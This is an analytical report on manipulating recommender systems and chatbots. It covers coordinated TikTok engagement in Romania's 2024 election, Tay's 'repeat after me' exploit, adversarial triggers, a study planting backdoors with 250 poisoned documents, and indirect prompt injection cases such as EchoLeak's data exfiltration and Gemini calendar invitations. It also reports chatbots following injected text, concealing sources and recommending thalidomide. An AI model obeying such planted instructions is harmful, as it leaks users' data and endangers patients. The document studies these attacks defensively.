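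Suppose the system shows a new video to 1,000 people and 40 of them like it, a rate of 4%. Only videos above 6% get a wider showing. If 30 coordinated accounts also open the video and like it, the rate becomes 70 in 1,030, or 6.8%, and the system shows it to another 20,000 people. If 4% of them like it, the overall rate drops to about 4.1% and the video stops spreading. To keep it above 6%, the organisers would need about 450 accounts in total. In this example, a few coordinated accounts are enough to promote a new video, but spreading it much further takes either far more accounts or a higher rate of likes from real viewers.

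Georgescu's supporters coordinated on the messaging app Telegram. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024), an investigation by an Atlantic Council research group, found that a channel called Propagator distributed more than 1,800 photos and videos and pointed members to separate groups for all 41 counties. Its moderators told volunteers to edit the clips before posting so that platforms would treat them as original. Supporters also left repetitive comments under posts by rival candidates and news outlets. Georgescu's name then appeared as a suggested search on the account of Elena Lasconi, his opponent in the runoff.

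Paid influencers provided an existing audience. A client that may have been a fake company used an online marketplace to order videos about the qualities of an ideal president, without naming a candidate. About 130 accounts posted such videos, most of which were not labelled as advertising. The price was about 390 lei (€78) per 20,000 followers. Other accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. Most of the influencers did not know whom they were promoting, according to the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note*, and the wording of the comments suggested that some commenters were fake. The method resembles a bandwagon attack, with influencers in place of popular items.

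Money also went to influencers who openly supported Georgescu. TikTok confirmed to the authorities that one Romanian, Bogdan Peșchir, had paid $381,000 to users involved in promoting Georgescu between 24 October and 24 November.

In December 2024, the Romanian outlet Recorder published a test of TikTok's defences. According to DFRLab, the entrepreneur Levi Elekes invented a politician and used code to push a video about him to a million views in an hour. Fake likes and comments also got the politician's name into TikTok's search suggestions. The test showed that outsiders could manipulate the view counter and search suggestions, but it is weaker evidence about the For You feed, since many of the million views may not have come from people.

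### The accounts TikTok removed

The best-documented part of the case is the list of covert networks that TikTok (2024) published and updated until 7 January 2025. These are the networks from that list that promoted Romanian candidates or parties:

| Date of announcement | Accounts | Followers | Operated from | Promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 December | 78 | 1,781 | Romania | Georgescu |
| 6 December | 12 | 1,704 | Romania | Mircea Geoană, an independent candidate |
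| 17 December | 21 | 123 | Romania | Nicolae Ciucă and his party, PNL |
| 17 December | 68 | 2 | Moldova | The Social Democratic Party |
| 17 December | 4,453 | 8,841 | Turkey | The nationalist party AUR and, to a smaller extent, Georgescu |
| 7 January | 22,764 more in the AUR network | About 3 per account | Not stated | As above |

TikTok disrupted the first two networks in late November and reported the others only after the annulment. Its investigators concluded that someone they could not identify had paid a seller of fake engagement to run the AUR network, which posted comments rather than videos.

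The AUR network had 27,217 accounts, close to the 25,000 that the intelligence service's note linked to Georgescu's campaign and described as becoming very active two weeks before the vote. Nothing published shows that these are the same accounts. The service did not list its 25,000 accounts, and TikTok described the network it found as mainly promoting AUR rather than Georgescu.

The service also found it significant that the 25,000 accounts did not share internet addresses, which VIGINUM explains made it impossible to link them to a single network. But separate supporters would likely have separate addresses too, and TikTok's data are partly consistent with this explanation. TikTok found 1,183 accounts that put the same campaign hashtag on all their videos. Of these, 76 existed only to promote Georgescu, while most belonged to real people who had posted voluntarily. A recommender would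 probably count a like from an instructed volunteer the same as any other like, and a search for fake accounts would miss it.

TikTok at first denied giving Georgescu preferential treatment and said it had found no evidence of a recent covert operation aimed at the presidential election, according to Romania Insider's *TikTok rejects Romania's allegation of preferential treatment given to far-right presidential candidate*. On 6 December, it described the networks it had found as small and domestic. The much larger network run from Turkey undercuts that description, although it was only partly about Georgescu. TikTok also said it had blocked nearly 45 million fake likes in Romania since September and removed 7 million more, but it did not say which candidates, if any, those likes were meant to help.

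Democracy Reporting International's *Skirting the Rules* team reported suspicious pro-Georgescu accounts that TikTok had missed, and TikTok removed 41 of them. The team found another 48 on 3 December.

### Effects on reach and votes

In the week of 10–16 November, before the vote, Georgescu's followers increased by 223% and his video views by 222%, according to figures cited by EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory. How much of this growth came from manipulation can only be inferred. DFRLab saw regular pulses of shares and saves on several of his videos, and likes that rose without a matching rise in views. Both patterns suggest automation, but DFRLab's researchers still considered it difficult to tell whether the surge was artificial or authentic.

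Some of the most striking numbers also cover the period after the vote. DFRLab counted 1.4 billion views for the campaign's twelve main hashtags, but published that figure on 12 December, when Georgescu was international news. It also reported that his followers grew by 2,541% in November, which includes the six days after his victory. According to the Interior Ministry, the jump to hundreds of millions of views came after 25 November. The ministry had found no campaign of artificial amplification on TikTok up to election day, which is hard to reconcile with the intelligence service's account.

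The campaign group Global Witness tested TikTok's For You feed and found that it favoured Georgescu over Lasconi. Albert (2024) points out in *TikTok and the Romanian elections* that it remains unclear how far malign actors caused the difference and how far it reflected what users wanted to watch. A feed that ranks by engagement would also favour a candidate with enthusiastic genuine supporters.

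No published evidence establishes how many votes the campaign won for Georgescu. The intelligence service wrote that the campaign "managed to ensure his victory", but gave no calculation to support this. VIGINUM cautions that a candidate's over-representation online is not enough to explain votes for him. Georgescu's message of religion, national sovereignty and hostility to the establishment also had its own appeal.

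Critics of the annulment consider the evidence far too weak for such a drastic step. Brussels Signal's opinion piece *Zero evidence* (2025) lists only four concrete findings for election day: about 100 paid influencers whose hashtags did not name Georgescu, 797 old accounts, a Telegram group with 1,088 users and the $381,000. It adds that the documents contain no suggestion of foreign funding. DFRLab, which was much more suspicious of the campaign, also noted that the intelligence agencies had given no concrete evidence for some of their main allegations, and that political coordination is not inherently illegal.

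The critics found it absurd that the 797 accounts dated from 2016, before TikTok existed under that name. According to Lupășteanu (2024), in *PresidentialElections2024/SRI specifications regarding TikTok network*, the intelligence service replied that people outside China could already open accounts on TikTok's Chinese predecessor by disguising their location. That explains how the accounts could exist, but not who opened them.

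The undisclosed payments are better documented than the effect on the recommender, and they may have broken electoral law whether or not they changed what the feed showed. The annulment was based on Romanian electoral law, so it does not show how much influence TikTok had.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34(1) requires their operators to identify and assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to elections and civic debate. Under Article 34(2), operators must consider how their recommenders affect those risks and how others might manipulate the service through inauthentic or automated use. Article 35(1) requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, such as testing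 and changing the recommender.

Whether a platform has broken these rules therefore depends on whether it assessed the danger properly and took suitable precautions, not on whether it was manipulated or an election was affected. For a recommender, a proper assessment might estimate how many coordinated accounts it would take to push a video into ordinary users' feeds, and whether the platform would notice in time. The Commission is also examining whether TikTok gave enough consideration to the language and circumstances of each national election.

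It is less clear how much precaution is enough. Albert, writing for the DSA Observatory, reports that the auditor KPMG could not form an opinion on TikTok's management of these risks. KPMG said it needed to know the criteria behind the Commission's own proceedings against the company. The DSA also did not fully cover the coordination itself, because Telegram did not have the same duties as TikTok.

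The election case is still open after two years. Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports that in October 2026 the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was still requesting information from TikTok and that the investigation was now also drawing on later European elections. Reports from November 2026 mention no decision. The DSA sets no deadline and caps fines at 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the pace "unacceptably slow" in Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). Romania was also slow, asking for a Commission meeting with the platforms only on 26 November 2024, after the first round. Slovakia, Austria and several other countries had arranged theirs before voting, according to Lefterescu (2026)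 in *România a cerut târziu reuniune cu giganții IT, prin intermediul CE*.

In a separate case against TikTok, the Commission has issued preliminary findings on addictive design, the protection of minors and, on 6 November 2026, feeds that draw users into ever more of the same content. Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026) describes these findings, which TikTok disputes. They concern how the feed normally works and do not establish that anyone manipulated it in Romania.

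### Measuring the manipulation from outside

To measure how fake engagement affected the videos' reach, researchers would need to know how often TikTok showed each video, when, in which country, and whether viewers found it through the For You feed, a search or an account they followed. They would also need a record of which likes, comments and views TikTok later judged to be fake. With both, TikTok or an auditor with access to the recommender could rerun the ranking without the fake engagement and compare the results. The result would still be an estimate, because some genuine users liked or shared videos they would otherwise never have seen.

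Outsiders have public totals, estimates from commercial analytics tools and whatever TikTok shows their own test accounts. TikTok offers researchers an official data feed, but the Romanian intelligence service relayed complaints that the feed contains less than researchers could collect from public pages. When TikTok bans an account, it also removes everything the account posted, so others can no longer examine the comments. In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to public data in the separate case.

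The European Commission is better placed because it can request access to TikTok's algorithms, and on 5 December 2024 it ordered the company to preserve data on risks to elections. But even a full record of who saw which videos would not show how those people voted. To learn that, researchers would have needed to survey the same voters before and after they saw the campaign and link their answers to their viewing histories.

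## Chatbots misled by their users and by planted web pages

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the slang of a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter and two messaging apps. "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," the company said, according to Fortune (2016). Within hours Tay was praising Hitler and blaming the US government for the 9/11 attacks. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 95,000 tweets, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019).

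Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, had set out to provoke Tay. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog by an outside software analyst, reconstructs the day from their posts. The first thread about Tay began at 11:00, and for nearly six hours people tried insults and slogans more or less at random. At about 16:50, a Twitter user found that Tay would repeat any text that followed "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan.

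### What Tay learned

Microsoft's first statement suggested that Tay's inappropriate responses were a result of its learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Two days after the launch, the company apologised and instead blamed a coordinated attack by a small group who had exploited a vulnerability. It admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not say what the vulnerability was.

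Most of Tay's worst tweets seemed to be text that users had told it to repeat, and users then shared screenshots that left out the request. Removing the repeat function would have solved most of the problem, unless Tay also learned from its users. In that case they were poisoning it, and it could have insulted people who had done nothing to provoke it. The analyst first claimed that the repeated text had entered Tay's language system and shaped its later replies. He withdrew the claim the same day because he could find no case of Tay reusing such text.

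The analyst did find one offensive reply that nobody had dictated. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum uses this reply as evidence that Tay had absorbed language from its attackers. The analyst considered it an ordinary mistake by a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text. Microsoft had trained Tay on public data before the launch, and the association could have come from that data. Settling the matter would require checking whether phrases in Tay's unprompted replies first appeared in messages that users sent it that day. The analyst had no access to Tay's code, and outsiders still don't know how much Tay learned.

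Chatbots of that period could learn this way. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose own bot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on. He searched his logs and traced the change to one particularly hostile user. Months later, after many other conversations, the bot still occasionally made racist remarks.

### Triggers and a one-dollar car

Researchers soon found ways to control language models that learn nothing from their users. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Eric Wallace and colleagues searched for a short sequence of tokens that would push a model towards a chosen output when placed in front of many different texts. It is the written equivalent of a universal perturbation:

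$$\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\tilde y,\, f(t;x))\big]$$

Here $t$ is the trigger, $x$ an ordinary input, $f(t;x)$ the model's output for the two together and $L$ its distance from the output $\tilde y$ that the attacker wants, averaged over many inputs. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, $e_i$, and the gradient gives an estimate of how the loss would change if another token, $e'$, took its place:

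$$\Delta L \approx (e'-e_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i} L$$

Wallace and his co-authors calculated this for every token in the vocabulary, tried the most promising replacements and repeated the process until the trigger stopped improving. With one of their triggers added, a model's accuracy at recognising that one sentence follows from another fell from about 90% to under 1%. Another trigger made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continued any text it received, write racist passages after harmless openings. They needed a model's weights to find a trigger, but some triggers also worked on other models. Many triggers were nonsense that a person would notice at once.

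By 2023, users could mislead chatbots with plain English. In December of that year, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, tested a ChatGPT-based chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He told it to agree with everything the customer said and to call each answer legally binding. Then he offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot accepted. This was direct prompt injection, because the chatbot followed Bakke's instructions instead of the dealer's. The chatbot had no means of completing a sale, and Bakke did not get the car.

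### Training data and search results

People can also influence a chatbot through documents that it learns from or looks up. An attacker who poisons training data publishes documents and hopes that an AI company will use them to train its next model. If the attack works, it changes the model's weights, so deleting the documents afterwards makes no difference, and the effect can last until the company retrains or replaces the model.

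A page planted for a chatbot to find through web search does not change the model's weights. It can work as soon as a search engine has indexed it, but only for questions on which the engine ranks it highly, and its influence ends when it drops out of the results. This attack also takes far fewer planted pages than poisoning the training data, because one page is a negligible part of a training set with billions of documents. If a chatbot retrieves five pages to answer an obscure question, one planted page is a fifth of them, and perhaps the only one that addresses the question. Such pages can carry hidden instructions or promote a product, but plain false statements are enough to mislead a chatbot.

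### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. One earlier experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described here. Larger models train on more data, so an attack that needs a fixed percentage of it is harder to carry out against them.

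Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models with each number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

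Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model that had learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. Behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger is called a *backdoor*. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

To measure the effect, the team compared the *perplexity* of the models' output with and without the trigger:

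$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability of each token given those before it. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and random text scores far higher. The team counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed.

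The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that the clean documents did not contain the trigger, so none of them contradicted the poisoned ones.

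A propagandist who wants a model to repeat a false claim about Ukraine has to compete with every accurate article on the subject. The experiment does not show that 250 articles would be enough for that, and the team leaves open whether more complex behaviour would need more documents.

They did test two other backdoors. One made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. The other, added during the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, used a trigger to make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. In the second case, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

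The largest model was small compared with commercial chatbots, and nobody has shown that the pattern continues at that larger size. The team also did not check whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training later. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They therefore say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

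An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data, which seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that someone could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. The altered text would make up about 0.27% of one common training set, well over a thousand times the share that was enough to attack the largest model.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

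The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials in dozens of languages. It has no connection with the newspaper Pravda. The network appeared in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and VIGINUM traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By one estimate, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have few readers; one of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month.

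The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was probably writing for software rather than people. Its researchers called this "LLM grooming" and explain the term in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reported that the network's content had appeared in answers from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and that Wikipedia articles cited it.

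NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a rate of 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*.

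| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each tested with three prompts | 13 questions, 5 of them adapted from NewsGuard |
| Wording | One neutral prompt, one that assumed the claim was true and one meant to produce misinformation | Yes-or-no questions, with a request for an explanation and sources |
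| Counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers collected | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated the claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The last two rows suggest that the two teams disagree mostly about how often chatbots repeat the network's claims. Their figures for this differ almost sevenfold, while they found links to the network at fairly similar rates. Whether a chatbot repeats a claim depends heavily on the question. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't banned it, but six of the ten chatbots gave a reason. Alyukov's team asked *whether* he had banned it, and their study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no answer to that question that cited the network.

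A third of NewsGuard's prompts were deliberate attempts to obtain misinformation, and some included instructions for getting around the chatbots' safeguards. Chatbots that complied with all of those prompts and answered every other one correctly would also have scored 33%. The Truth Social answers show that this isn't what happened, but without a breakdown by type of prompt, we can infer little about ordinary users from the overall figure. NewsGuard also put answers that repeated a claim with a warning in the same category as answers that stated it as fact. Alyukov and colleagues criticise this and point out that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts.

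NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in the subject. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) published the audit on 6 March, and four days later NewsGuard (2025) launched a service to protect AI companies from foreign influence operations. The audit could still be right, but this interest is a reason to want the missing details.

The lower figure has weaknesses too. The second team collected all 416 answers on one day, 22 April 2025, several weeks after NewsGuard had publicised the claims, so the companies had had time to correct them. The team also used only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, and a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably. The 5% figure is still the better guide for someone who asks a chatbot directly whether a rumour is true, while NewsGuard's figure is more informative about people who already believe the rumour or want help to spread it.

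Alyukov and colleagues also dispute the explanation, attributing most of the citations to *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They argue that if the network had succeeded in grooming chatbots, its sites should appear in answers to all kinds of questions about the war. But the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced no citations. All 34 came from narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories, such as one about 13 supposed Pentagon laboratories in Armenia.

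This is good evidence that the network has little influence where reliable coverage exists, but it is weaker evidence against manipulation, because a data void is where one would most expect a planted page to work. The team replies that a network trying to exploit such gaps would concentrate on niche topics, whereas this one republishes everything. But republishing everything will fill many gaps without looking for them. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, distinguishes false stories that happen to end up in search results from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems, though the two can look the same in a chatbot's answer.

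Neither audit provides much evidence about training data. Citations show what a chatbot found in a search, and 28 of the 34 came from Microsoft's Copilot. Gemini never cited the network, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim. Those errors may have come from its training data, other websites or guesswork. Researchers could narrow down the source by asking the same questions with search switched off, or by comparing models trained before and after the network began publishing.

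In November 2025, an author at the University of Technology Sydney (2025) retested two of the claims NewsGuard had used, this time on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots rejected the claims and linked to fact-checkers. The test was informal, and by then fact-checks of NewsGuard's examples had filled the gap in online information about them.

### The hot-dog champion

An attacker can also create a data void by inventing a topic. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that did not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search products were repeating the claims to people who asked about the subject, but Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did not.

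The false claims appeared too quickly to have come from training, so they came from a search. The Pravda network published millions of pages, but Germain needed only one because no one else had written about his topic to contradict him. His test is weak evidence about well-covered subjects, and a false belief about hot dogs is harmless. But the same method could work for a claim about a private individual or a small company, since there may be just as little written about them.

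### Defences

Operators can prevent the kind of attack that Tay may have suffered by not letting a chatbot learn from its users in real time. Staff can then examine messages before using them in later training. This delays an attack and gives the operator a chance to notice it, but messages that look harmless may still get through, and the model adapts more slowly. Microsoft chose a blunter method for Tay's successor, Zo, which was active from 2016 to 2019. Zo avoided politics and religion and left the conversation if a user persisted. A general-purpose chatbot with that rule would be useless for news.

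An attacker who poisons training data has to commit to the documents first, which gives the developer the advantage of being able to inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards. A filter for incoherent text would probably have caught the gibberish in the 250-document experiment. It would not catch a well-written false article, and even a filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents fails against someone who publishes 25,000 of them, because 250 remain. Souly and colleagues also suggest testing finished models for backdoors and continuing to train them on clean data, which weakened the backdoor they tried it on.

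Search results are harder to clean up by blocking websites. NewsGuard points out that the Pravda network keeps adding new domains, and that the claims it republishes remain available from the original sources. Ranking pages by their record of accuracy would help more, provided the system also recognises copies. Otherwise it would count 20 sites carrying the same article as 20 independent sources. But a strict ranking would also push down small, accurate sites, which may be the only sources on obscure topics.

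Showing the sources lets users check an answer if they can tell which sources are reliable. Of the answers Alyukov and colleagues examined, 30 cited the Pravda network without endorsing the false claim. Only one of these identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the network's stories as one side of "conflicting reports". Such a citation can make an unreliable site look respectable even when the answer is correct.

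The team would like search engines to attach a warning when a query falls into a data void and to pass the warning on to the chatbots that use their results. A chatbot could then tell the user how little evidence there is. In Germain's case, it would have been enough to say that his own website was the only source for his victory. Some search engines already show such warnings, but inconsistently.

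## Instructions hidden in messages that an assistant reads

Thomas Germain's hot-dog page misled chatbots with false statements alone. A web page, email or calendar entry can also contain an instruction meant for the assistant that reads it. If that assistant can search a mailbox or control the heating, a stranger may be able to make it do so by getting it to read the right text.

### Why a model follows text it was only asked to read

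Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. The program around the model joins the developer's instructions $s$, the employee's request $u$ and the emails $d$ into one sequence, with special tokens that mark where each part begins. The model chooses each token of its reply using the probabilities

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid s, u, d, x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is the reply so far. The emails enter this calculation in the same way as the developer's instructions. The markers are tokens too. Training makes the model likelier to follow the text after one marker than the text after another, but this is a learned tendency, and the wording of an email can outweigh it.

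Assistants that take actions use the same process. To search a calendar or send a message, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the sequence. An email that makes such a request more probable can therefore cause an action, and nothing in the request shows whether the employee or the email prompted it.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the contents of a form to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for data. Checking the format of the input doesn't help much, because natural language has no fixed structure to check, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*. A rule against ever following instructions in outside text would also make assistants less useful, because an employee may well want the assistant to do what a manager's email asks.

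### Instructions from third parties

Direct injection, such as Chris Bakke's test of the car dealer's chatbot, can harm other people if the system holds their data. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user who gets a poorly secured hospital system to list its HIV patients.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that someone other than the user puts in text an assistant reads. They showed that Bing's chatbot, which could read the page open in Microsoft's browser, followed instructions on the page that were invisible to the visitor. An attacker could also send the instructions by email or trick users into pasting them into a chatbot. None of these routes requires access to the assistant, and they take much less technical skill than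 most attacks on machine learning. The team also expected attacks on assistants that read a person's email and act on it. Within two years, researchers had demonstrated such attacks on products from Microsoft and Google.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its public vulnerability identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

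*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how instructions hidden in an email could reach Copilot. Microsoft used a classifier to catch emails with injected instructions. The researchers worded theirs as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI, so the classifier let the email through. Copilot read the instructions only when the recipient asked it a question and its search retrieved the email. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email that covered many everyday office topics.

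Copilot's model now had the stranger's email and the company's data in the same input. Following the email's instructions, it picked out the most sensitive information and put it into the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers load images automatically, and a request for that address sends the data to whoever runs the image's server.

Microsoft had two safeguards against this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but missed some less common ways of writing them. The Copilot page loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Teams service that would fetch any address it received, and so passed the request on to the attacker's server. The attacker also wrote in the email that its "recipient" should never refer to it, and Copilot left it out of the sources it showed.

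In a blog post, Willison calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He blames what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. EchoLeak needed no click, unlike the earlier attacks he describes, in which the data left when someone clicked a link.

Published severity scores for CVE-2025-32711 differ. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 9.3 out of 10 (critical). Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists 7.5 (high), a score based on a serious loss of confidentiality but no damage to data or services.

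Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a product in use, but the only known theft was the researchers' demonstration. According to the same paper, Microsoft's patches reportedly added ways to keep outside emails out of some of Copilot's answers. Excluding those emails blocks the attack, but Copilot also misses any relevant information in them.

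### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Google's Gemini assistants have a central model that plans each task and separate agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and other services. As a precaution, only the central model can start an agent, and the agents cannot see each other's working text. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) got around both limits by putting instructions in the title of a calendar invitation.

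The attacker needs the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar has to accept the invitation. Some people set their calendars to accept invitations only from senders they know, which would stop a stranger but not a former partner. When the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events, the calendar agent reads the invitation's title and passes it to the central model. In the researchers' test, the title contained an instruction to wait until the user next said something like "thanks" and then use Google Home. When the user thanked Gemini, the central model started the Home agent, which opened the windows. Other invitations made Gemini turn on the boiler or the lights.

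The same method deleted appointments, started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, and sent an email's subject line to an outside server. Nassi and colleagues assessed 14 outcomes in all. They relied on someone else's earlier demonstration for one, the storing of false information in Gemini's long-term memory.

To rate the danger, they adapted a method from the car industry. They scored how easy each attack was from 0 to 3 on six factors and took the average. An attacker with a laptop (3), a computing degree (2), no restriction on timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a victim who makes an everyday request (2) scores

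$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6}=2.5$$

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely", which means that an attack would be easy to carry out. The score does not estimate how many people will try. The researchers combined it with the worst of four kinds of harm, which made opening the windows a critical risk and turning on the boiler or lights a high one. Ten of the 14 outcomes were rated high or worse. (The paper gives the share as 73%, but ten out of 14 is 71%.) The researchers ran all the tests on their own accounts.

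The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It then required users to confirm more sensitive actions, tightened its handling of web addresses and added classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google said that these protections reached all users before the researchers published. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of the attacks working.

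### Medical chatbots

A chatbot that can only talk may still do harm if people act on its advice. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues tested whether injected text could make chatbots recommend dangerous or unsuitable treatments. They wrote 12 conversations with patients, including a pregnant woman with nausea and a person with a tension headache. They ran each conversation on each of three small commercial models, three times with an injection and three times without, for 216 runs in total.

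Each conversation had six turns. In the third, when the patient asked for treatment, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message. Some instructions adapted the harmful suggestion to the patient's circumstances. Others cited invented studies or guidelines, mainly to get past the models' stronger safeguards against the most dangerous drugs. The team counted an attack as successful if the chatbot made the unsafe recommendation in the fourth turn, and checked in the sixth whether it was still making it.

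| Model | Unsafe recommendation, turn 4 | Still made at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without an injection, the chatbots made the unsafe recommendation in 4 of 108 conversations. With one, Claude 3 Haiku still refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to the pregnant patient, but the other two models recommended it every time. In October 2025, the team repeated the thalidomide conversation with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a refined injection. These models recommended the drug in 14 of 15 conversations with the injection and in none of the 15 without it.

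The study also reports success rates by level of harm, but the numbers of conversations at two of the levels don't match its list of scenarios. A bigger limitation is that the researchers put the instructions into the patient's own message. In the second experiment, this simulated malicious code running in the patient's browser. The model therefore received the instructions as the user's words, which it is trained to act on. An attacker with that much control could also change the chatbot's reply on the screen directly. The 94% success rate applies to attackers who have already broken into the conversation, and instructions on a stranger's web page might work much less often.

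### What people have planted on the open web

In April 2026, two companies reported on prompt injections they found on public websites. Google searched several monthly snapshots of the web from the Common Crawl archive, each containing two to three billion pages. It looked for phrases typical of injections, used Gemini to classify the intent behind each match and had people check the results. Most of the early matches were articles explaining prompt injection.

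Many of the genuine cases were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Some website owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, or assistants to recommend their business. Others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found few attempts to steal data, and none were advanced. Several sites contained commands to delete a user's files, which Google considered unlikely to succeed.

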